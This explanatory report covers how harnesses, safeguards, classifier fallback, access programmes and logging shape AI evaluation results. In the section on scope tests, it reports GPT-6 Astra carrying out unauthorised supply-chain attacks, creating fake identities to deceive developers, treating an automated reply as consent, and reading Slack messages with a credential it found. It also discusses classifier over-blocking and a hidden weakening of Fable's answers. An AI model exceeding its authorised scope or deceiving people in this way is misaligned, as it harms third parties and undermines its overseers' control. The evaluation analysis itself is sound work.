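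The apparent size of the harness effect also depends on which models and tasks are compared. The harness will seem important if the models are almost equally good, but a model that is far better than the rest may win in any harness. Task length matters because a harness has little history to lose when the task is a short factual question. Zhang and colleagues limit their argument to models of similar ability and to long tasks, in which an agent has to use tools, recover from errors and keep track of its progress.

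Averages also hide differences in how a harness affects each model. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, a specialist harness for GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, helped some models and hurt others, while a self-debugging harness for ScienceAgentBench made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. If a harness raises one model's score by ten points and lowers another's by ten, its average effect is zero.

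Training may create some of these interactions. Anthropic adjusts Claude Code to each new model and can also train Claude inside it. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. They could not tell whether this was because the models and Claude Code were developed together.

An inefficient harness may still have a normal success rate if the tester lets it run long enough, and the waste then appears only in the cost. With a tight limit on tokens, the same harness would fail more often. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising the usual limits on computing changes both the measured capability of agents and the apparent speed of progress. A study that reports success rates but not the computing budget may therefore miss most of the difference between two harnesses.

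### Who gets the credit for a score?

Zhang and colleagues object that people use the same benchmark score to rank models, track the field's progress and decide which agent to deploy. People can use the combined score for a model and its harness directly only when deciding what to deploy, because the buyer gets both together. For the other two purposes, they need to know how much each contributed.

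They express this by treating a score *B*(*M*, *H*) as a function of model *M* and harness *H*, and dividing its variance into three parts:

Var(*B*) = variance due to models + variance due to harnesses + variance due to their interaction

A tester who uses a single harness can't estimate the last two terms. One option is to give every model the same harness and disclose which one it was, but the resulting ranking holds only for that harness. The other is to vary both the models and the harnesses, which also shows whether the ranking changes between harnesses. The smallest useful design runs two models in each of two harnesses on the same tasks.

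Some people expect harnesses to stop mattering as models learn to manage their own memory and recover from their own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues reply that harnesses have become more complex as models have improved. Gundlach and colleagues also expect harnesses to stay important, but acknowledge that future models might build the tools they need. The four studies support only the narrower claim that, among similarly capable models on long tasks, the harness can matter as much as the model, and sometimes more.

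Some of the published evidence for larger effects comes from a vendor, Morph. Zhang and colleagues took their SWE-bench Pro comparisons from a leaderboard run by Morph, which also supplied the evidence that adding one search tool changed which of two models ranked higher. Their own experiment does not depend on that leaderboard.

### Does a harness change measured safety?

Most safety benchmarks test a bare model, which receives a question and returns an answer. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether those results hold when the same model works inside a scaffold. Gringras registered the hypotheses in advance and scored 60,112 answers from six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4.

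The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A sycophancy test measures how often models adopt the user's opinion. The fourth mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look suspicious, so a model can lose marks by refusing too little or too much. Across all four, models without a scaffold gave the safe answer 75.9% of the time.

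| Scaffold | How it works | Change in safe answers, with 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools | −0.8 points (−1.2 to −0.2) |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it once | −0.8 points (−1.5 to −0.2) |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, works on them separately and combines the results | −7.3 points (−8.1 to −6.4) |

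Gringras decided beforehand to treat an average effect within 2 points of zero as practically equivalent to no effect, provided the whole 90% confidence interval fell within those bounds. The interval ran from −1.19 to −0.30 points for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 for the multi-agent scaffold. Both effects are statistically significant but too small to matter by this standard.

The ReAct result provides little evidence about agents with powerful tools. The models had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search the text of the prompt. They used a tool in about a quarter of the recorded cases, and the scaffold called the model again only after it had used one. In the other cases, ReAct added instructions to the prompt but no further steps.

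Map-reduce lowered scores partly because three of the four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and the model usually left out the answer options when it split a question into parts. It saw them again only when it combined the results. On TruthfulQA, the rate of correct answers fell from 83.5% to 64.2%. The study counts a wrong answer there as unsafe, so some of the apparent loss of safety may be due to the missing answer options.

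In a further experiment, five models answered matched questions in their own words instead of choosing an option, and the share of safe answers rose by 19.6 percentage points on sycophancy, 5.7 on TruthfulQA and 4.8 on BBQ. The two formats were scored differently, which may explain the whole increase.

The average again hides large differences between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change across all models with data for that test was only 0.4 points, which would mislead a developer using either model. Gringras concludes that each combination of model and scaffold needs its own test.

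Opus 4.6 was both a subject of the study and the main model used to build its software. Without it in the sample, the effect of map-reduce shrinks from −7.3 to −5.6 points but remains clear. Also, the benchmarks measure what models say, which may poorly predict what an agent does with access to a computer.

A wrapper that can stop an agent's actions may have a larger effect. In computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI counted how often a model caused an outcome the user would not have wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 22.0% of cases without Auto-review, a safeguard that checks the model's actions, and in 4.3% with it. Astra's rate fell from 2.4% to 1.8%. Auto-review reduced the gap between the models from 19.6 percentage points to 2.5. OpenAI was testing its own safeguard, and outsiders have not confirmed the figures.

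### Three conditions for a test

An evaluator has to choose a harness and decide which safeguards to leave on. The right choices depend on what the reader wants to know.

| Type of report | Test condition | Question it answers | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best elicited performance | Best known harness, large budget, safeguards off | What could the weights do if the safeguards failed? | Assuming that ordinary users can get the same |
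| Performance as deployed | The harness, safeguards and permissions of a particular kind of user | What can that user get now? | Treating a refusal as a lack of ability |
| Common minimal interface | The same simple harness for every model | How do models compare under this constraint? | Treating the score as the model's limit, or as a forecast of how it performs in a product |

AISI used the first condition for Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI disabled the models' safeguards and gave them a goal but no method. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6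 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results are still only a lower bound on what the weights could do. AISI believes a better harness, a bigger budget or human guidance could improve them. But the attack was easier because no security team was watching the network, some Windows protections were off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The models might therefore do better than this in the same network but worse in a real one. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* points out that the public versions have protections against cyberattacks that AISI's test versions lacked.

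At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The version released to the public refuses to create even proof-of-concept exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* attributes its cybersecurity results to Daybreak Blue, a special access programme, and not to the default product. Ordinary customers would learn little from the score about the help they can expect, but a government deciding how well OpenAI should protect the model's weights would have good reason to take it seriously.

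For the customer, a test of the deployed product is more useful, provided that the report states the type of account and the date, since the provider may later change the classifiers or the harness. Some of the answers can also come from a fallback model. When OpenAI tested Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical tasks, it used answers from Claude Opus 5 wherever Anthropic's service refused. The result approximates what a customer with fallback switched on would get.

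Anyone comparing models needs a common interface, such as ARC Prize's Standard harness. OpenAI's comparison of computer-use safety across companies also used a generic harness, without Auto-review or the other protections OpenAI's customers normally have. This made the comparison fairer but exaggerated the risk Sol poses to people who use it with those protections.

Evaluators have to choose the conditions for safety tests, just as they do for tests of skill. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company tests how the model responds to harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to make sure the model itself behaves acceptably. Its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, also leave out the production classifiers. OpenAI therefore describes the jailbreak results as a measure of one layer of protection, not of the whole product.

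### Two tests of whether Astra stays in scope

Companies hire security testers to attack particular systems, and anything outside the agreed scope is off limits. AI agents that do this work need to respect the same boundary. Two tests of whether GPT-6 Astra does so appear to give contradictory results.

OpenAI built its test after its agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible hacking task and records whether the model attacks anything beyond the authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none.

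On 28 September, AISI reported on its blog that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the real target depends on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In these simulated attacks, Astra created fake identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews, and put malicious code into open-source projects.

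The presence or absence of classifiers cannot explain why the order of the two models reversed. Sol went out of scope far more often than Astra in OpenAI's test, but completed far fewer attacks than Astra in AISI's. Although AISI had switched off the classifiers that should block such attacks, Sol was also unprotected in both tests.

OpenAI's test counted any move beyond the authorised target, while the 29.2% counts only completed supply-chain attacks. Completing one takes skill as well as a willingness to ignore the rules, so a weaker model may score better because its attempts fail. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in a range of unauthorised activities at a higher rate than the older models.

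The two settings also gave the model different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI set a trap around a hacking exercise, while AISI simulated a wider world of developers, code projects and internet services. AISI then rewrote its instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so unclear instructions cannot explain all of the behaviour.

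Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as consent, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A product that required a person's explicit approval might have stopped some of these attacks, but AISI's figures do not show how many.

Each result has a weakness. OpenAI designed its test around a known failure, and later added a note to the system card about how the test relates to Astra's training. It also warns there that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. AISI says the main limitation of its own result is simulation awareness. Astra may have noticed signs that the environment was not real and acted more recklessly or more carefully as a result.

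OpenAI also replayed internal Codex tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, across 54,218 tasks, Astra was flagged 34 times for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times. Astra's rate is about six flags per 10,000 tasks. In one case, Astra used a service credential it had found to read Slack messages. The tasks were mostly everyday jobs, so this rate reflects ordinary coding work better than either scope test does, but it is less useful for predicting what an agent does when it faces a hard security problem.

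The three figures for Astra (0%, 0.06% and 29.2%) are therefore compatible. None of them is a general probability that the model will exceed its authority. A company planning to use Astra for security testing should give most weight to the AISI result, then repeat the test with its own harness, instructions and safeguards. The company will also need strong isolation, since agents have taken unauthorised actions against real systems during such tests.

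An evaluation's result depends on more than the model, and European guidance reflects this. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models should use state-of-the-art elicitation and reduce the risk that a model hides its abilities. They can do this by adjusting the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing budget, or by training the model further.

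Under the code, testers should match both what realistic misusers could bring out of the model and the context in which people are expected to use it, including its scaffolding and tools. Meeting the first standard means measuring something close to best elicited performance, and the second is closer to a test of the deployed product. ARC Prize's Standard harness would probably meet neither standard for Astra, because both attackers and ordinary developers can use OpenAI's API with retained reasoning and compaction.

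## How do classifiers, fallback models and access tiers change what each user gets?

A test of a deployed product applies only to users who have the same safeguards and permissions as the tester. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic began offering Claude Fable 5 to the public with new safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic charged the same price per token for both, and the safeguards explain nearly all of the difference in what the two groups could obtain.

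### From classifier to fallback

Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads for every request. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, this includes stored memory, content from connected apps, web search results and files. A colleague's document can therefore trigger a block when someone asks for a summary of a shared folder.

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation* (using one model's outputs to train another). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the service ran the request again on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. For Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, this switching is on by default. The user sees a notice, and a label names the model that answered. The conversation then stays on the Opus model until the user switches back. The flagged text remains in the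 conversation even then and can trigger another block, so Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a block pauses the conversation.

Developers who use the API have to arrange the fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that no setting covers a whole account, so every call has to include the fallback instruction. If an application's retry button builds its own request without that instruction, the user could get an answer from Opus 4.8 on the first attempt and a refusal on the second. In a job with several agents, only the agent that triggered the block moves to the fallback model. If Anthropic's servers handle the fallback and the classifier stops Fable partway through an answer, Opus 4.8 continues from the unfinished text. A single report may therefore contain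 work by two models of different ability.

Opus 4.8 also has safeguards of its own, so the second model may refuse as well.

### What Anthropic and outsiders measured

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The company claims that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in the rest. Anthropic also tested Fable 5 on exploitation and other offensive hacking skills, and reported that the classifiers prevented it from making any progress.

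Both results come from Anthropic, and the hacking result depends on how the company set up the tests. Nobody tried to evade the safeguards, and blocked requests were refused instead of being answered by Opus 4.8. The result is good evidence that the classifiers catch openly offensive requests, but it doesn't measure what someone could achieve in the app with fallback switched on, because that also depends on how capable Opus 4.8 is and what it refuses.

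The biology safeguards have changed the most since launch. Fable 5 started with almost all biology queries blocked. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. The change mostly helped healthcare professionals and people asking about lab results, symptoms or biology lessons. By then, Opus 5 had replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model for biology queries.

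In November, Anthropic reported a further fall in blocks with Fable 5.2, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security. These are all relative changes, so users can't work out from them how often blocks still occur.

*Behold Mythos!*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI website, reports that Fable 5 with fallback scored four points higher than Opus 4.8 on the Intelligence Index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Fable therefore kept a lead across a wide mix of tasks, even though Opus 4.8 answered the blocked requests.

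Results on specialised tests are very different. When OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its rivals in September, it left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three life-science benchmarks because they refused most of the questions. OpenAI is a competitor, but Anthropic agrees that Fable is not yet usable for professional biology research. Fable 5.1 came out after the August update, so the narrower classifier had not removed the problem.

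Published benchmark tables can hide this loss. In Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity and protein design, where the loss is likely to be large, the table gives only the Mythos score. OpenAI's launch table also lacks Fable's own scores on ExploitGym, an exploit-writing test like ExploitBench. A footnote explains that the scores in its Fable columns are from Mythos.

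### A formula for fallback

A simple formula connects the small average effect with the large effect on specialists. Let *b* be the share of a user's requests that the classifiers block, and suppose that every blocked request goes to the fallback model. Then:

effective success = (1 − *b*) × main model's success rate + *b* × fallback model's success rate

In the following invented example, the main model succeeds on 0.80 of requests and the fallback model on 0.60.

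| Invented user | Share blocked (*b*) | Success with fallback | Success without fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Biologist | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.08 |

A user's success rate is lower than an unrestricted user's by *b* multiplied by the difference between the two models' success rates. This is 0.05 × 0.20, or one percentage point, for the office worker and 18 points for the biologist. The biologist pays the same price but gets a service only slightly better than the fallback model.

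An average can easily hide this. Suppose the classifiers block 90% of biologists' requests and nobody else's. If biologists send only about 5.6% of all requests, the overall share of blocked requests is 5%. Biologists would have a success rate of 0.62 and everyone else 0.80, but the provider could accurately report an average of 0.79.

Anthropic's figure of under 5% can't be used directly as *b* in the formula, because it counts sessions and *b* counts requests. A session with one blocked request counts the same as a session with twenty. The formula also assumes that blocked requests are no harder than the others. A more exact version would use the main model's success rate on the requests that pass and the fallback model's success rate on the blocked ones.

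If the fallback model itself refuses a share *c* of the requests it receives, the last term becomes *b* × (1 − *c*) × the fallback model's success rate on the rest. In the biologist's case, a *c* of 0.30 lowers overall success from 0.62 to about 0.46.

The formula is least accurate for long tasks, where one blocked step can end the job. If each step has an independent probability *q* of a block, the chance of completing *n* steps without one is (1 − *q*)^*n*. For a 50-step task with a 1% risk at each step, this is about 61%. If the model would otherwise complete the task 80% of the time and the developer has not set up a fallback, the success rate falls to about 48%. The simple formula, with *b* = 0.01 and zero success after a block, gives 79%.

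In practice, blocks tend to cluster, since a file about malware may trigger the classifier each time the agent reads it. Some tasks are therefore blocked repeatedly and others not at all. A fallback lets the task continue, but the weaker model usually handles the remaining steps, so a block at step 5 does more harm than one at step 45.

The same formula describes what someone misusing the model can get. If they request only things the classifiers reliably catch, *b* is close to 1 and their success rate is close to that of the fallback model, so the safeguard can be no safer than the fallback model. This helps explain why Anthropic chooses the fallback model by subject. In *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant biological risk. The newer Opus 5.5 is stronger in biology,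 so it has classifiers similar to Fable's and falls back to Opus 5.

### The cost of a cautious classifier

A *false positive* is a request that a classifier blocks but should have allowed, and a *false negative* is one that it allows but should have blocked. Making a given classifier stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

When very few requests are harmful, most blocks will fall on harmless users. Suppose a provider receives a million biology requests, of which 100 are harmful. These numbers are invented:

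| Classifier setting | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 99%, wrongly blocks 5% | 99 | 1 | 49,995 |
| Lenient: catches 90%, wrongly blocks 1% | 90 | 10 | 9,999 |

Under the strict setting, only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful. The strict setting stops nine more harmful requests but also blocks 39,996 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only if missing one harmful request does more harm than about 4,400 false alarms. Missing a request for help with a biological weapon could do that much harm, though missing a question about billing software plainly wouldn't.

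Anthropic launched Fable with broad biology safeguards because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. Fallback strengthens this argument because a user whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer, but from a different model.

A provider can also reduce both kinds of error by building a better classifier. Anthropic believes it partly did this in August by retraining the classifier to distinguish more finely between harmless requests and *dual-use* requests, which could serve either a beneficial or a harmful purpose. The company also claims that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as the previous ones despite blocking much less. Outsiders would need data on both kinds of error to confirm this, because a more lenient setting could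 also reduce blocks.

Better classification won't help every legitimate user. Anthropic intends its classifier to block dual-use biology, so if an honest virologist asks a dual-use question and is sent to a fallback model, the company does not count a false positive. The August improvement could therefore be real and make almost no difference to that virologist. Anthropic illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that cause blood pressure to crash. A request about such work may read the same whether the sender wants to treat patients or poison them.

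How much researchers lose depends on how much better the restricted model is. Anthropic estimates that Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for its own protein experts. But in August 2026, it wrote that outside biology and chemistry researchers would still be limited to its Opus-class models, except for the first participants in a new access programme. On a later test of designing proteins that bind to a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% without safeguards. That gap is small, but a Fable user would lose more because they would fall back to the older Opus 5.

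Computer security defenders have reported similar frustrations. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code to find interesting patterns in new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer uses version-control software, and having the classifier block the question. AppSec Santa (2026) reports a block on a question about a worm that targets Claude Code. Both incidents involve the safeguards that Anthropic introduced with Opus 4.7 in April, before Fable existed. They illustrate false positives, but two anecdotes can't establish how often false positives occur.

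The problem continued with Fable 5. When Anthropic restored the model after a suspension in June, it acknowledged that the model's cybersecurity safeguards also include a safety margin. In September 2026, the company said its false-positive rates were lowest in biology, distillation and AI development, which implies a higher rate in cybersecurity.

A block can delay users and also cost them money. In June, Bricken and colleagues told developers that Anthropic did not charge for input if a classifier stopped a request before the model produced any output. By September, the company was charging for such blocks in biology, distillation and AI development to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A researcher with a harmless biology question may therefore pay for the blocked request and then for the answer from Opus, although Anthropic credits part of the cost of switching.

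### Who gets fewer restrictions?

Providers often can't tell from a request's wording whether it comes from a virologist or a poisoner, so they also look at who is sending it. Anthropic's first programme for this was Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Its members are organisations that protect important software and infrastructure. For later expansions, Anthropic planned to prioritise infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. SecurityWeek reports that the programme focuses on organisations that meet strict security requirements. In June, members could upgrade to Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

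In October, Anthropic opened its Mythos models to a wider group of defenders through an expanded Cyber Verification Program. The programme had previously offered a single level of access to some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now describes three levels:

| Level | Who can apply | Work it allows | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
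| Red Team Access | Organisations whose testers attack systems with permission | Penetration testing, exploit development | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids or interbank transfers | Attacks on critical infrastructure with permission; research into the most severe techniques | 25 | None |

The checks become stricter at each level. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An established testing firm that wants Red Team Access needs evidence such as a recognised accreditation or public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such evidence can still apply if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.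 Existing Glasswing members move to this level without another approval for current models.

Approved users still face several restrictions:

- Anthropic prohibits some activities at every level, including denial-of-service attacks, extortion and mass destruction of data.
- Classifiers remain in place, and Anthropic warns that they may still block permitted work.
- Participants normally have to let Anthropic retain their data, although some customers have exemptions.
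- Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, and those clients may not prompt it.
- The company can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

After a large organisation is approved, an administrator has to assign the access to particular teams. A qualified engineer at an approved company can therefore still get the public version's refusals.

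Some honest defenders will not qualify. Individuals can't apply for Red Team Access, so an independent penetration tester can get it only through an organisation. When Anthropic launched the three levels, it also listed reasons for turning organisations away. Some of these don't imply that the applicant intends harm, such as a legal environment in which a government could compel access, or a customer base consisting mainly of military, intelligence or law-enforcement bodies.

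Claude Enterprise customers can also use Mythos for security in a narrower way. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that they could run the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. With Mythos 5.2, they can use Claude Security without joining the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic can vet these customers less strictly because the product limits what they can ask the model to do.

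Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers verified life-science organisations access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models for their own research and development, with safeguards that are more permissive towards biology. The company first described the idea in June as a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but with the cybersecurity safeguards still on. A drug company admitted under that plan could have used the full model to design proteins but still been refused help with an exploit. By November, organisations could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through the programme.

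OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity skills in a similar way. At launch, the public version could review code for security problems and write patches, but refused more advanced work. OpenAI planned to loosen these restrictions through its Daybreak programme, starting with confirming vulnerabilities, analysing malware and building systems to detect attacks. Anthropic permits similar work under Defense Access. OpenAI did not say in the launch announcement who would qualify for Daybreak. But its approvals for trusted access are narrow, so one approved employee can't unlock Astra for a whole company.

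When a request is blocked, Anthropic's public service usually offers an answer from another model, whereas for Astra, OpenAI describes refusals and additional checks that may slow, pause or stop a task. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. If no other model takes over, the last term in the fallback formula is zero, and a user with many blocked requests loses much more than they would with a fallback.

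Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access gives AI companies a new kind of power, because they help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. An approved security firm can offer work that an equally skilled rival can't. Anthropic has since published its criteria and opened the lowest level to individuals, which makes the choice less arbitrary. But the company still decides who gets access, and at the highest level it decides together with one country's government. The main argument for accepting this is that releasing Mythos to everyone without safeguards would also give it to attackers, while withholding it from everyone would leave defenders without it.

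Anthropic is also considering "account trust signals" to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Two people who send the same words may therefore get different answers, even if neither has applied for special access.

### Are users told?

In Anthropic's own apps, the notice and the label show users that a fallback has occurred. Users can then take this into account when judging the answer, rewrite the question, apply for access or try another company's model.

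The signal is less obvious in the API. Bricken and colleagues explain that a response contains a marker at the point where the model changed. But once a conversation has moved to Opus 4.8, later requests can go there directly, and those responses contain no marker. Developers need to check the usage record, which lists every model that worked on the response. A company that records only the model it requested will attribute some of Opus 4.8's answers to Fable. Users of that company's product may know even less, because they see only what the company shows them.

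Fable 5 also launched with a limit that users were not supposed to notice. It applied to requests aimed at developing frontier language models, the most capable models of their time, including requests about systems for training a model across many computers and about the design of AI chips. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the limit was described on page 13 of the system card. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable would still respond to these requests, but with "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness" that were "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

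Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's reasons from the system card. Anthropic worried that its models might help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. It also noted that its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models. These are reasons to have a limit, but they don't explain why it should be secret. Secrecy might help because people who see a block know they need to change their approach, while someone who gets a poor answer without explanation may give up.

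The disadvantages are more serious. Users who receive a weakened answer can't tell it from an ordinary mistake, so they may build on faulty work or spend days looking for the error in their own code. Honest users also have more reason to doubt every disappointing answer, including those the limit didn't affect. As with the 5% figure for fallbacks, a small average can hide a large effect on a particular group. The limit would affect only 0.03% of requests overall, but it could affect a large share of the requests from someone who trains language models for a living.

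The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the policy "appalling", and the former White House adviser Dean Ball called it "shockingly hostile". Within two days of the launch, Anthropic promised to make the limit visible. In a statement to *WIRED*, the company apologised and admitted that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

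The restriction remained, but it became an ordinary fallback. On its help page, Anthropic now lists a narrow set of AI development tasks alongside cybersecurity, biology and distillation, and says that users will see the switch. Opus 5.5 has similar classifiers and falls back to Opus 5. Anthropic also says on its help page for the two Opus models that "all fallbacks are transparent".

That promise covers changes from one model to another, but under the original limit, Fable itself continued to answer, only less well. Users therefore also have to rely on Anthropic's separate commitment to make the AI development safeguards visible. An outsider could look for a hidden limit by comparing answers to similar questions inside and outside the restricted area, but it would be hard to rule out that the model is simply weaker there.

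Anthropic withheld some AI development skills from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 during training, which makes this even harder. The company announced the decision, but users see no notice when they ask for help with one of those skills, because no classifier has blocked the request and no fallback model has answered it.

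## What do telemetry and prompt logging add to control?

Logging can help the provider act sooner to ban users who misuse the model. It can also help the provider build classifiers that block similar requests from other people, but it can't change an answer that a user already has.

How much a ban helps depends on how quickly the user can come back. Suppose a misuser keeps each account for *D* weeks before the provider closes it, and then needs *g* weeks to get another. Over a long period, they have access for this share of the time:

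*D*/(*D* + *g*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a user who misuses the model keeps an account for four weeks before being banned (*D*) and takes one week to open another (*g*). That user has access 80% of the time. If better monitoring cuts *D* to one week, the share falls to 50%. If stricter identity checks then raise *g* to four weeks, it falls to 20%. Monitoring achieves little on its own if a banned user can open a new account within minutes.

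Better classifiers also affect people who never appeared in the logs. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes several groups that used Claude to write software for weapons. Anthropic used the findings to improve its safeguards and has added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

### Metadata, classifier results and full text

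A provider can keep three kinds of record, which differ greatly in how much they reveal.

| Record | Examples | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Account, time, network address, number of requests | Accounts that seem to share an operator; a key suddenly in use from a new place | What the user asked for |
| Classifier results | Type and severity of each flag | Repeated attempts in a restricted area | Whether the flags were correct |
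| Full text | Prompts, outputs, uploaded files | The user's purpose, targets and progress | Work done outside the service |

Zero data retention (ZDR) mainly removes the full text from what providers store. Anthropic still keeps safety classifier results for customers with ZDR agreements, and can store text when needed to comply with the law or combat misuse. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse.

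In one of the weapons cases, a researcher in China used Claude to build software for jamming radar and suppressing air defences. Account metadata and flagged content helped Anthropic link the user to Chinese military research institutions. But Anthropic could learn only from the text that the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan partway through the project.

Storing full text also lets a provider recheck old conversations with a better tool. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's own report, describes a fault that had switched off both the blocking biology classifiers and the recording of their flags for one group of contractors. Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could run a newer model over them. With only classifier results, it would have had nothing to review. Apart from authorised tests, the model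 flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

### Why linked requests reveal more

Some requests look harmful only in combination. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A network administrator might ask either question, but together they could be part of a plan to break in.

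Weak evidence can also accumulate. In an invented example, 1 user in 10,000 is a misuser, and a certain kind of request is 1.2 times as likely to come from a misuser as from an ordinary user. By Bayes' rule, after *n* such requests from the same user:

odds that the user is a misuser = (1/9,999) × 1.2^*n*

| Linked requests | How far the evidence multiplies the odds | Probability of a misuser |
|---|---|---|
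| 1 | 1.2 | 0.012% |
| 30 | 237 | 2.3% |
| 45 | 3,657 | 27% |
| 60 | 56,348 | 85% |

A system that checks each request separately and keeps no record of it stays at the first row. If the misuser splits the sixty requests equally between two accounts and the provider does not connect them, each account stays at 2.3%. The length of the record matters too. A 30-day log holds all sixty requests if the misuser sends two a day, but only thirty if they send one a day.

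The calculation assumes the requests are independent once the type of user is known, so that each one adds fresh evidence. Real requests are rarely independent in this way. A security researcher who asks one question about malware will probably ask many more, and the later questions add little evidence beyond the first. If the sixty requests come from ten projects and each project counts as only one piece of evidence, the probability falls from 85% to about 0.06%.

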